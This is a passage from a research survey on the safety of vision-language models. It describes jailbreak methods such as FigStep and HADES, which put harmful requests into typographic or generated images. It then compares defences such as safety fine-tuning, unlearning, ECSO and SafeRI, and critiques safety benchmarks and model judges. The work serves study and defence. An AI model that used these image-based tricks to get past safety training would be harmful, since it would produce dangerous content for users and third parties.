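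### Harmful requests in ordinary pictures

FigStep is a black-box attack. The attacker rewrites a harmful question as the heading of a list and puts it in a picture above empty numbered items. The accompanying text sounds harmless because it only asks the model to fill in the list, and the harmful subject appears only in the picture.

Gong and colleagues tested this on SafeBench, a set of 500 questions written by GPT-4, with 50 on each of ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict. They ran the attack five times per question, judged the answers by hand, and counted a success if any of the five was harmful. The table gives success rates in per cent for six open VLMs.

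| VLM and its language model | Question as text | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna 7B | 57.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna 13B | 45.4 | 88.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 23.8 | 82.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna 7B | 50.6 | 68.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna 13B | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| CogVLM | 8.2 | 87.0 |
| Average | 44.8 | 82.5 |

Some rows don't show a failed refusal. CogVLM handled questions without an image so badly that it often replied that the image did not contain the information, and MiniGPT-4 with the larger Vicuna answered most harmful questions even as text. The clearest case is MiniGPT-4 with the more thoroughly trained LLaMA-2-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 5.1% of the questions as text and 76.9% as pictures on the seven topics that did not involve expert advice. Gong and colleagues also selected 150 questions, across three topics, that this model had always refused as text.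 GCG, the suffix attack of July 2023, succeeded on at most 10% of the questions in any topic at its default settings, while FigStep succeeded on 38% to 86%, depending on the topic.

The wording of the attack does not explain the difference. On a subset of 50 questions, Gong and colleagues compared sending all the words of the attack as text with putting the heading and list in a picture. With the picture, the success rate rose from 60% to 92% on the larger LLaVA-1.5, from 30% to 90% on MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2-Chat, and from 0% to 82% on CogVLM.

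But putting a harmful question in a picture was not enough either. When the picture showed the original question and the text asked for an answer, the attack succeeded in only 0%, 26% and 4% of cases. Gong and colleagues think a direct question is more likely to trigger safety training than a request to complete a list. If they are right, some refusals learned from text carried over to writing in pictures, and FigStep worked by combining the picture with a task that made refusal less likely.

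FigStep also had some success against GPT-4V, although OpenAI used a tool to detect harmful text in images. The attack raised the success rate from 18% to 34%, and a version that split the forbidden phrase across several pictures reached 70%.

In March 2024, Li, Guo and colleagues at Renmin University of China introduced HADES, an attack that combines pictures of text with other kinds of image (*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, 2024). It moves only the harmful keyword into the picture and adds a computer-generated harmful scene, which GPT-4 helps to make more harmful over five rounds. For open models, HADES also adds an optimised adversarial image. On 750 harmful instructions, it succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 in 90.3% of cases with the adversarial image and 78.5% without it. Also without the adversarial image, Google's Gemini Pro Vision gave harmful answers in 71.6% of cases and GPT-4V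 in 15.1%.

### Did visual training erode the refusals?

Researchers have offered three explanations for these failures. Training a language model to work with images may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. An image may shift the model's internal representations away from those that trigger a refusal. Or safety training may not carry over to images because it used only text.

LLaVA's visual training had no category of requests for the model to decline. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training weakens refusals by sending the same text-only prompts to several VLMs and to the language models they were built on. One of their tests, XSTest, has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal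 phrase as an answer.

The smaller LLaVA-1.5 answered 26.5% of the unsafe questions, compared with 9.5% for the original Vicuna. MiniGPT-v2, a successor to MiniGPT-4, answered 19.0% of the harmful instructions in AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues had released with GCG. Its underlying language model, LLaMA-2-Chat, answered none. So visual training weakened refusals even for requests without an image. LLaVA-1.5 also answered more of the safe questions than Vicuna, 91.2% against 74.0%, which suggests it had become more compliant in general.

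Part of the cause was harmful material in the training data. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data as unsafe. After Zong and colleagues removed them and retrained the model, it still answered 22.5% of the unsafe questions, more than twice Vicuna's rate. The larger model's rate fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, almost to the 5.5% of the corresponding Vicuna model.

The evidence conflicts on whether changing fewer weights during visual training preserves more refusals. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Zong and colleagues found that the smaller LLaVA-1.5 was less safe when trained this way, answering 31.0% of unsafe questions with LoRA and 26.5% without it. Li and colleagues tested the same model with harmful images and found it safer with LoRA, with an attack success rate of 62.8% instead of 68.1%. The disadvantage that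 Zong and colleagues found disappeared once they cleaned the data, so the model may have learned the harmful examples more readily with LoRA.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that erosion cannot be the whole explanation. They sent their 750 harmful instructions as text to the original language model and to the VLM with no image, with a blank image, and with a harmful photograph related to the request. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

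| VLM | Language model alone | VLM, no image | VLM, blank image | VLM, harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (language model fully trained) | 28.9 | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 (trained with LoRA) | 0.1 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 (language model frozen) | 0.1 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.5 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4V | 1.1 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

A general loss of refusals would appear as a difference between the first two columns. LLaVA-1.5 showed no such loss, but a blank image doubled its rate of harmful answers. MiniGPT-4 is stronger evidence that images can cause harmful answers without a general loss of refusals. Its language model was frozen, so visual training could not have eroded it, yet a harmful photograph raised the rate from 2.8% to 23.5%. FigStep's success against MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2-Chat is similar evidence.

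Visual training could also weaken refusals in ways that a test without images misses. If nearly every training example with an image has a helpful answer, the model may learn to treat an image as a reason to comply. That would fit the results for the two MiniGPT models, which both use LLaMA-2-Chat. When given a blank image, the model with a frozen language model gave harmful answers in 8.8% of cases, while the one trained with LoRA did so in 34.0%. But the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

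### Does an image shift the request away from refusal?

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, found that VLMs could still refuse harmful requests but often failed to do so when an image was present. They gave five VLMs 1,110 harmful text requests, each with a harmless picture that wasn't needed to answer the request. Four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the picture, but all five did so nearly every time when it was removed and the weights were left unchanged.

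Gou and colleagues suggest that adding an image changes the language model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers it computes from its input. Safety training teaches the model to refuse when these numbers fall in certain regions, and an image may move them outside those regions even if the model still understands the request.

Gong and colleagues had looked for such a change directly by plotting, in two dimensions, the last-layer vectors that models computed for harmful and harmless questions on three topics. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the two kinds of question formed separate groups when presented as text, even when the text contained all the words of the attack, but the groups overlapped when the questions were presented as FigStep pictures. Gong and colleagues concluded that image-text matching had taught the models to understand the content of pictures without extending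 their safety training to it.

The plots fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence for it. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a difference the model can still use. In CogVLM, the groups overlapped even for text. The plots also cannot show whether moving the representations back would make the model refuse again.

A control experiment by Gou and colleagues complicates their own account. Their defence, ECSO, has the VLM describe the picture in words and then answer from the description alone, with a reminder to be harmless and ethical. With ECSO, 91.8% of the smaller LLaVA-1.5's answers to the 1,110 requests were harmless. When they put the picture back alongside the description, the figure fell to 85.6%, still far above the original 20% or so. So the picture itself made the answers somewhat less safe, but the description and the reminder probably account for most of the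 improvement on these requests. The picture mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark where it carries the harmful content.

### Did safety training fail because it contained no images?

Nobody had trained the language models inside early VLMs to refuse harmful images. If that is why refusals failed, safety training with images should fix the problem, and more safety training on text should help little.

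Zong and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on either an existing collection of text-only safety examples or their own dataset, VLGuard, which pairs images with instructions and suitable answers. The text-only data stopped the model from answering plain AdvBench instructions but reduced FigStep's success rate only from 90.4% to 87.0%, while VLGuard reduced it to zero.

The two datasets also had very different effects on harmful text requests about harmless pictures. The original model answered 87.5% of these requests, compared with 85.1% after text-only safety training and 0.9% after training on VLGuard. Text-only training made almost no difference when an image was present, even though the harmful part of the request was in the text, where the training should have helped.

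Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, found the opposite with another training method. Several of them had worked on *Jailbreak in pieces*, the attack that hides a harmful subject in a harmless-looking image. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from particular outputs. Their method minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{normal}}$$

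$L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model assigns high probability to a set of harmful answers, so the minus sign trains the model to make them less likely. $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is low when the model assigns high probability to refusing the same requests. $L_{\text{normal}}$ measures how much the model's answers to ordinary questions differ from the original model's.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained only the language model inside each VLM, and only on text. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, this cut the success rate of *Jailbreak in pieces* from 75.7% to 7.5%, as judged by Llama Guard, and that of JailBreakV, a more varied set of attacks, from 37.5% to 1.8%. On LLaVA-1.6, the rate fell from 54.9% to 2.1% for *Jailbreak in pieces* and from 40.7% to 1.6% for JailBreakV.

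They explain this by the difference between recognising a harmful request and avoiding a harmful answer. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. If the model fails to recognise one and starts on a harmful answer, it tends to carry on. Unlearning makes the harmful text itself less probable, whatever came before. In one example, their model began to explain how to make the illegal objects in a picture, then switched to a refusal mid-sentence. Because a VLM always answers in text, this training could work without covering every form of input.

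This result seriously challenges the view that safety training must include images, but it does not directly contradict Zong and colleagues, because the two groups used different methods, data and attacks. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test their text-only unlearning on FigStep, because they had used FigStep to train the comparison models.

Their comparison also varies both the type of data and its diversity. After unlearning on FigStep's images, the *Jailbreak in pieces* attack still succeeded 28.5% of the time, much more often than after unlearning on text. But FigStep is a small dataset in a single format. When they used ordinary safety training on JailBreakV's more varied images, the rate fell to 7.9%, almost the same as with text-only unlearning. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether it includes images.

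### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would build two VLMs from one language model that refuses reliably. One VLM would keep the language model frozen, and the other would put it through visual training on carefully cleaned data. Researchers would then give both VLMs the same requests as text, as text with a blank image, and as a picture of the text. They would have to exclude any picture that a model could not transcribe correctly, because a model that misreads a request may look safe.

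If erosion is the main cause, the frozen model should refuse in every format and the other model should often fail to. If both fail only when there is an image, the cause could be either a shift in representations or a gap in coverage. To tell these apart, researchers could measure the average difference between the model's representations of text and pictures on harmless requests, then subtract it from the representations of harmful pictures. If the model then refused the harmful pictures but still answered harmless ones, the shift would have been blocking refusals it had already learned. If it began to refuse only after training on images, that would point to a gap in coverage.

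The last two explanations may be parts of the same one. A model given safety training without images can represent harmful pictures differently from harmful text, and this difference may stop it from refusing. It would still be useful to test whether correcting the representations is enough, because that would take much less work than collecting images of every kind of harm. The same test could compare unlearning with ordinary safety training on identical text, using FigStep as one of the attacks. That comparison would settle much of the disagreement between Zong and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues.

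### Training VLMs to refuse harmful images

Researchers developed remedies without first agreeing on why refusals failed. One was to train models on VLGuard, whose training set has only 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, with about 3,000 instructions and answers written by GPT-4V. Each harmless image comes with both an acceptable and a harmful instruction, so a model cannot learn to refuse or comply from the image alone. Training the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on this set, together with 5,000 ordinary examples, took less than an hour on two GPUs.

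The main drawback was that the model refused harmless requests more often. It answered 80.8% of XSTest's safe questions, down from 91.2%, though this was still more than the original Vicuna had answered. Without the 5,000 ordinary examples, the figure fell to 41.6%. The model's average score on general image-question benchmarks rose slightly, from 61.4 to 62.8. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks might still succeed, and white-box attacks did make the trained models more harmful.

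In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a much larger dataset of 100,788 examples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The answers came from 12 models, and GPT-4V chose between them on harmlessness and helpfulness. The team trained LLaVA-1.5 on these preferences in two ways: with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to favour the preferred answers, and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method often used in RLHF.

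Both methods cut the average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 20.5% to below 1%. On the researchers' own test of 265 harmful questions, the share of unsafe answers fell from 44.2% to zero. Training on a small part of the data was much less effective. With DPO, 1,000 examples lowered the share only to 26.0%, while 10,000 lowered it to 0.4%.

The model also needed to see bad answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on pairs from only the three safest models, a simple text attack that told it how to begin its reply still worked 65.4% of the time. With pairs from all 12 models and a similar amount of data, the attack worked 6.5% of the time. Training both the language model and the projection layer, which converts images for it, also helped. In a DPO experiment with 30,000 examples, this lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 1.6% to 0.6% and made almost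 no difference on text. This would make sense if the way images enter the language model is part of the problem, although both rates are very low.

Zhang and colleagues report no significant loss of general ability. SPA-VL and VLGuard are hard to rank because the two groups' measurements differ even before training. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 complied with 98.1% of plain AdvBench instructions, whereas Zong and colleagues found 6.5% for the same size of model. Differences in prompt format or scoring may be responsible.

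In experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, unlearning on text took about 2.2 hours, compared with 14 for training on images. Accuracy on questions about images barely changed, going from 68.2% to 68.5%. The quality of text answers seems to have dropped more. LLaVA-1.5's answers to a set of ordinary questions had an average score of 0.31 from an automatic model of human preferences, down from 0.49, though the drop was small for LLaVA-1.6.

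### Intervening while the model answers

ECSO needs no training. The VLM first answers as usual, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model describes the picture and answers again without seeing it. Otherwise it keeps its first answer. This works because VLMs are better at recognising harmful answers than at avoiding them. When Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from the smaller LLaVA-1.5, half of them harmful, the model classified over 95% correctly, and including the image made little difference.

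On MM-SafetyBench pictures that combined a generated scene with text, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper gives the starting average as 32.1%, but its results for the eight categories and its stated gain of 37.6 points both give 48.8%.) The model lost little usefulness. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly flagged about 1% or fewer of its answers as harmful on three general benchmarks, and its score on one of them, MMBench, fell from 64.6 to 64.2. The drawback is mostly extra computation, since every answer needs a check and some need two further steps. ECSO also depends on the language model's own refusals, so it offers less protection to a poorly trained model.

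A more recent method, *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026), intervenes before the harmful answer is complete. It adds a small classifier that reads the VLM's internal state before each new token. If the classifier estimates the risk of harmful output at more than 80%, it switches on a set of LoRA weights for the next eight tokens, and for longer if the risk persists. Otherwise, the original model runs unchanged. Ma and colleagues trained the LoRA weights on answers that they had cut off just before the first harmful token and continued with a safe ending.

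They tested SafeRI on Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model from Alibaba, against DPO and against leaving the same LoRA weights on permanently. All the training data came from SPA-VL. The safety score averages five benchmarks, and the general score averages three tests of ability.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6 | 67.9 |
| SafeRI | 88.9 | 67.6 |
| LoRA weights always on | 89.4 | 60.4 |
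| DPO | 88.9 | 45.0 |

SafeRI was almost as safe as the permanent version and lost far less ability. The large loss from DPO contrasts with Zhang and colleagues' results on LLaVA-1.5, but Ma and colleagues trained the DPO version only as a comparison for their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully. SafeRI's effect on ability varied between models. On the 4B version of Qwen3.5, the general score fell by 1.5 points while safety improved by only 0.7.

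The original Qwen3.5-9B already responded safely to 94.9% of the HADES items, so SafeRI had little left to correct. LLaVA-1.5 had failed on most of HADES two years earlier, but its attackers had optimised images specifically against it. Recent models still do badly when a request is harmful only in a particular setting. MSSBench tests this by pairing the same kinds of request with equal numbers of safe and unsafe scenes, so a model that always complied or always refused would score about 50%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 52.3%, and SafeRI raised this to 56.9%. Leaving the safety weights on permanently produced a score of 66.1%, but lowered the model's XSTest score from 90.5% to 81.3%.

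## What did the safety benchmarks measure, and did they need the images?

A safety benchmark consists of test items and a rule for scoring the answers, and the rule effectively defines "safe". In the first benchmarks for VLMs, a model was safe if it gave no harmful answer when a harmful request came with a picture. To pass later benchmarks, a model had to recognize dangers that arise only from the combination of text and picture, and still help with harmless requests. Researchers raised the standard partly because models could do well on earlier tests using the text alone.

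### Harmful requests with matching pictures

In November 2023, Liu, Zhu and colleagues released *MM-SafetyBench*. They had GPT-4 write harmful questions for 13 scenarios based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, and dropped those that GPT-4 answered precisely. For each of the remaining 1,680 questions, they picked out the key phrase and made three images of it: a generated picture, a typographic image, and a combination of the two. They then reworded each question to refer to the image instead of naming the subject, which produced 5,040 image-text pairs. GPT-4 also judged the tested models' answers.

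The smaller LLaVA-1.5 had an average attack success rate of 41.0% when the questions were given as text and 72.1% with the combined images. But these averages mix different definitions of safety. In eight scenarios, such as fraud and malware, an answer was unsafe if it included harmful content. For legal, financial and health questions, a safe answer had to warn of the risks and say that the model was not certified to give advice. In two political scenarios, the model had to avoid expressing an opinion. The table shows the published rates, in per cent, averaged separately for the two groups of scenarios.

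| Scenarios | Text only | Generated picture | Typographic image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with harmful content | 11.4 | 16.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Five on professional advice and politics | 88.4 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 98.6 |

In the second group, LLaVA-1.5 failed almost every time even without an image, so those scenarios mainly measured whether it added disclaimers and stayed out of politics. In the first group, images raised the failure rate substantially, but nearly all of the increase came from readable text. A picture of the dangerous thing raised the rate by less than 5 points, while an image of the written phrase raised it by 44. MM-SafetyBench therefore largely measured the weakness that FigStep exploited. Janus-Pro, a newer model, still had this weakness when Ye and colleagues tested it in 2025. It gave harmful answers to typographic images about illegal activity 97.9% of the time,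 compared with 79.4% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5.

Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, defined safety much more broadly in the same month. They tested 21 models on unusual inputs and under attack. More than 8,000 of their questions contain no harmful request. Some ask how many objects of a certain kind appear in a photograph with odd textures, poses or weather, and others ask whether a rough sketch shows a particular object. Adding a hypothetical change to the question, such as someone removing an object from the scene, lowered accuracy by 17.1 points on average. Computer vision researchers had long treated such errors as safety problems, but language-model researchers would simply consider them wrong answers.

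The attacks in this benchmark were closer to the jailbreak research of that summer. Tu and colleagues optimised images against three VLMs, using the method of Qi and colleagues, and scored the answers with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. The images made toxic answers 2.1 times as likely on the models they were built for, but raised the rate by only about 5% across all the models. Another test needed no images. Tu and colleagues sent 100 harmful text requests to four language models and to the VLMs built on them, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The VLMs complied with 6.8% of the requests and the original language models with 1.3%, which supports the view that visual training weakens refusals.

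Luo, Ma and colleagues released *JailBreakV* (2024), a benchmark of 28,000 image-text pairs. According to *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), it covers 16 kinds of risk and five attack methods, and was used to test ten models by attack success rate alone. For most of the pairs, Luo, Ma and colleagues added images to jailbreak texts that others had devised for language models, and they found that these texts often worked on VLMs too. JailBreakV therefore largely tests weaknesses that VLMs inherit from their language models.

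### Harm that arises only in combination

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach with a benchmark called SIUO. In each item, the text and the image are harmless on their own but call for caution when combined. The benchmark has 167 items in nine areas, including self-harm and privacy.

Based on early tests with GPT-4V, SIUO identifies three abilities that a model needs: combining what the text and the image convey, knowing the relevant laws, customs and dangers, and working out what could happen if it simply answered. A model may lack any of these, so it may give an unsafe answer because it did not recognize the danger rather than because it failed to refuse. The user may not have noticed the danger either, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak knows what they want.

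Such items are hard to write. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) screened SIUO for reuse and kept 129 pairs. They rejected plainly dangerous images (such as someone lying on railway tracks), texts that hinted at death, and far-fetched combinations. They were even more selective with MM-SafetyBench, keeping only 430 pairs because many of the generated pictures did not convey the intended harm. This may also be why generated pictures had so little effect on LLaVA-1.5.

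MSSBench, the benchmark of paired safe and unsafe scenes on which Qwen3.5-9B scored little better than chance, also dates from 2024. Its pairs, like the benign confounders of the Hateful Memes Challenge, expose models that react only to the words. Shi and colleagues give its size as about 1,900 items, while *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 752.

### When the text gives the harm away

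In late 2024, Hu, Liu and colleagues argued in *VLSBench* (2025) that most safety benchmarks for VLMs did not need their images. They were trying to explain why training on text alone had made VLMs safer in work by Chakraborty and colleagues, which seemed odd if images posed a danger of their own. Their explanation was visual leakage, where the text of a test item already reveals the harm that the image was meant to carry. For example, a picture of a gambling scene might come with a request for help setting up an illegal gambling site, which a model can refuse without looking at the picture.

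To measure leakage, Hu and colleagues used a safety classifier $J$, which labels an input as safe or unsafe. An item with text $T$ and image $I$ leaks if

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

In other words, the classifier flags both the whole item and its text without the image. They applied this test to four datasets, using a version of Llama Guard that can process images. The table gives the results as percentages of all items in each dataset.

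| Dataset | Unsafe with image | Also unsafe as text alone |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep's questions | 54.8 | 54.4 |
| JailBreakV, original requests | 65.4 | 65.0 |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| VLSafe | 91.4 | 91.1 |

When the classifier labeled an item unsafe, it almost always did so without the image too. This does not show that almost every item leaks, because the classifier labeled about 45% of FigStep's questions and 69% of the HarmBench items safe, although people had collected them as harmful. Some of these items may be harmful because of their images. A classifier that is bad at interpreting images would miss them and make leakage look nearly universal.

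Leakage also depends on which version of an item researchers use. The FigStep attack keeps the harmful subject out of the text, but the FigStep example that Hu and colleagues give has a harmful question in the text too. MM-SafetyBench includes both an original question and a reworded one that no longer names the subject. Using Hu and colleagues' criteria, Lou and colleagues list seven of eleven earlier benchmarks as leaking, including FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES. Their list also includes MSSBench, although its paired scenes should penalise a model that relies on the text.

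A constructed example shows how leakage can distort a score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful items, of which 800 leak and 200 can only be recognised as harmful from the image. A model refuses 95% of the leaking items and 40% of the others, and answers the rest harmfully. Its attack success rate is

$$\frac{800 \times 0.05 + 200 \times 0.60}{1000} = \frac{40 + 120}{1000} = 16\%$$

The model fails 60% of the items that need the image, even though its overall attack success rate of 16% looks fairly safe. If the same model had refused only 80% of the leaking items before safety training on text, its attack success rate would have been 28%. The training would then seem to have made it much safer with images, even though its performance on the 200 items that need the image had not changed. Leakage can also reverse a ranking. A second model that refuses 80% of the leaking items and 90% of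 those that need the image has an attack success rate of 18%, slightly worse than the first model's 16%, even though it fails only a sixth as many of the items that need the image.

### What text-only training could and could not do

Hu and colleagues built VLSBench to remove the leaks. It has 2,241 image-text pairs in six categories, such as violence, illegal activity and self-harm. For some pairs, GPT-4o wrote an image description and a harmful question about a dangerous object or situation. For others, the open model Qwen2-VL-72B wrote a harmful question about an existing image. GPT-4o then rewrote each question to sound harmless, and an image generator produced pictures from the descriptions. GPT-4o removed pairs in which the image and question didn't match or were no longer dangerous, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand. One pair combines an image of drugs and syringes with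 a question about how much to use for fast results "with this equipment".

GPT-4o classified each answer as a refusal, a safe answer with a warning, or unsafe. By this measure, 6.6% of the smaller LLaVA-1.5's answers were safe, compared with 21.4% of GPT-4o's own answers and 49.8% of those from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored highest.

Hu and colleagues then compared safety training with and without images. The table gives the percentage of safe answers from the smaller LLaVA-1.5. The two kinds of image-text training used the VLGuard and SPA-VL datasets.

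| Safety training | JailBreakV | FigStep's questions | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 50.6 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning on text | 95.8 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuning on images and text (VLGuard) | 81.9 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| PPO on images and text (SPA-VL) | 88.0 | 96.4 | 99.7 | 35.5 |

Text-only training did about as well as training with images on the older datasets but worse on VLSBench, although no method made LLaVA-1.5 respond safely in even half of the VLSBench cases.

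This may resolve part of the disagreement about whether safety training needs images. Zong and colleagues found that text-only training hardly affected FigStep, while Hu and colleagues got 96.4% safe answers with FigStep's questions. If Hu and colleagues left the harmful question in the text, as in their example, the two results are compatible. Text-only training would work when the danger is in the text and fail when it is only in the picture.

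But leakage doesn't explain all of Chakraborty and colleagues' results, because their text-only unlearning also worked against *Jailbreak in pieces*, where the text is vague and the image supplies the harmful subject. When Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with this method, it gave safe answers to all of JailBreakV's original requests. The model also kept repeating itself, so it scored zero on two tests of general ability, and a model that broken rarely says anything harmful. Chakraborty and colleagues reported little loss of ability in their own models, so the damage may come from how Hu and colleagues ran the training.

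The results for Qwen2-VL-7B, a more capable model, also weaken the case for images. Text-only training raised its share of safe answers on VLSBench from 13.8% to 67.4%, while training with images raised it to 78.4%. Text-only training therefore produced about five sixths of the gain from training with images, on a benchmark designed to make text-only training insufficient. Perhaps Qwen2-VL understands images well enough to apply what it learned from text, or perhaps it began adding warnings to everything. VLSBench has no harmless items, so its results cannot rule out the second explanation.

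The rewritten questions may not be completely neutral either. On a sample of 200, the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 20.5% without information about the image. Adding a description of the image raised this to 33.5%. Qwen2-VL gave more safe answers without the image (29.5%) than with it (16.0%), perhaps because it declined to answer questions about a missing picture.

### Safe by accident

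A model can also avoid harmful answers because it misunderstands the question. When Liu and colleagues built MM-SafetyBench, they noticed that some models misread the writing in an image and others described the picture when asked for harmful advice. They therefore reported a refusal rate alongside the attack success rate. An open model called IDEFICS gave few harmful answers mostly because its replies were irrelevant, while LLaVA-1.5 understood the requests but rarely refused. None of the models they tested combined a low attack success rate with a high refusal rate.

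In 2025, Paul Röttger and colleagues turned this into a scoring category in their Multimodal Safety Test Suite, or MSTS. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) describes the suite as 400 prompts, two for each of 200 images, that are dangerous only when text and image are combined. For example, a user might say they plan to print a million of "these" and attach a picture of a banknote. An answer is "safe by design" if the model recognises the risk and responds appropriately, and "safe by accident" if the answer is harmless only because the model missed the risk. Any other answer is unsafe. Each prompt also has a text-only version that names the object, so researchers can measure the image's effect directly.

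The distinction matters because safety that comes from a lack of ability may disappear as models improve. A model that cannot read a product's label won't explain how to misuse the product, but a later model that can read it might. The attack success rate would then rise even though refusals had not weakened.

Noe and colleagues found some important differences among answers that would be classed as "safe by accident". They tested five models on a Japanese version of MSTS and had people rate the answers on a five-point scale whose middle score meant safe but useless. Raters separately noted whether the model had recognised the image. In 38 cases it clearly had not. Of those answers, 25 were safe but useless, and nine were unsafe, for example because the model recommended a different dangerous action. The other four were both safe and useful. In one of these, the model mistook a real banknote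 for a fictional one of ten times the value, but still warned that counterfeiting is a crime.

Replacing the name of an object in the text-only prompts with a picture of it did not significantly change how often the three open models gave unsafe answers. However, the models tended to give more short, unhelpful replies to the prompts with pictures. An attack success rate would therefore show almost no effect of the image, even though users were getting worse answers.

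### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Benchmarks with only harmful items, such as MM-SafetyBench and VLSBench, cannot distinguish such a model from one that refuses only harmful requests. Researchers test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with harmless items that look sensitive. XSTest does this with text, and MOSSBench, which Lou and colleagues list at 300 items, does it with images and text.

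Lou and colleagues included both kinds of item in SaLAD, a benchmark of 2,013 questions with real photographs from everyday life. In one unsafe item, a user asks whether a potted plant makes the room look better, and the photograph shows the plant on top of an air conditioner, where vibrations could shake it off. SaLAD counts a plain refusal as a failure because it would not help the user. The model has to point out the danger and explain it.

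Of the 18 models tested, 15 answered more than 95% of the safe items properly. The models did much worse on the unsafe items, where the best one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave an adequate warning only 57.2% of the time. Models missed the danger far more often than they over-refused. Lou and colleagues also found that safety prompts and safety training improved results considerably on SIUO but little on SaLAD, which suggests that a model can learn to refuse more often without getting better at noticing hazards.

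### Can a model judge the answers?

People can score a few hundred answers reliably, but a benchmark with thousands of items and a dozen models produces too many to read. Most VLM benchmarks have therefore used another model as the judge. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of three computer vision engineers and concluded that GPT-4 judged about as well as the engineers. In *SafeBench* (2024, unrelated to the FigStep dataset of the same name), Ying, Liu and colleagues used a jury of models to try to make the scores more reliable. They found widespread safety problems in the 21 models they tested.

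More recent checks of automatic judges have produced conflicting results. Lou and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with people on 93.9% of a balanced sample from SaLAD, while the newer GPT-5 agreed on only 83.3%. Noe and colleagues found that without a reference answer to compare against, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash detected only 24% to 34% of the answers that people had rated unsafe.

One reason for the conflict is that a judge can have high agreement with people while missing most unsafe answers. In Noe and colleagues' data, people rated about 11% of the answers to prompts with images as unsafe, so a judge that called every answer safe would agree with them about 89% of the time. A balanced sample avoids this problem but does not show how the judge would perform where unsafe answers are rare.

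These errors also change the scores that models receive. A judge's recall is the share of truly unsafe answers that it detects, and its precision is the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. From these we can calculate the rate of unsafe answers it would report:

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

Gemini 3 Flash, shown the image but no reference answer, detected unsafe answers with a recall of 0.32 and a precision of 0.58. At a true unsafe rate of 11%, it would flag about 6% of answers. GPT-4o, shown both the image and a reference answer, had a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.30, so it would flag about 26% of the same answers, more than four times as many. Its low precision came partly from marking down curt but safe replies that differed from the detailed reference answers.

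The judges also favoured some models. Both gave GPT-5 higher scores than people did, but GPT-4o overrated GPT-5, which comes from the same company, more than it overrated any other model. This raises doubts about benchmarks such as VLSBench, where GPT-4o rewrote the questions, filtered the items, judged the answers and was one of the models tested.

### What newer benchmarks measure

Benchmark creators have since begun scoring answers on more dimensions. In December 2025, Jia and colleagues released OmniSafeBench-MM, a common platform for 13 attacks and 15 defences, which they tested on 18 models. Earlier papers had used different comparisons and judges, so their results were hard to combine. OmniSafeBench-MM rates an answer on how harmful it is, how well it matches the user's intention and how much detail it gives, so a vague answer to a dangerous request no longer counts the same as detailed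 instructions. Jia and colleagues found that some defences made answers less harmful but also less helpful, while others preserved helpfulness but left weaknesses in place.

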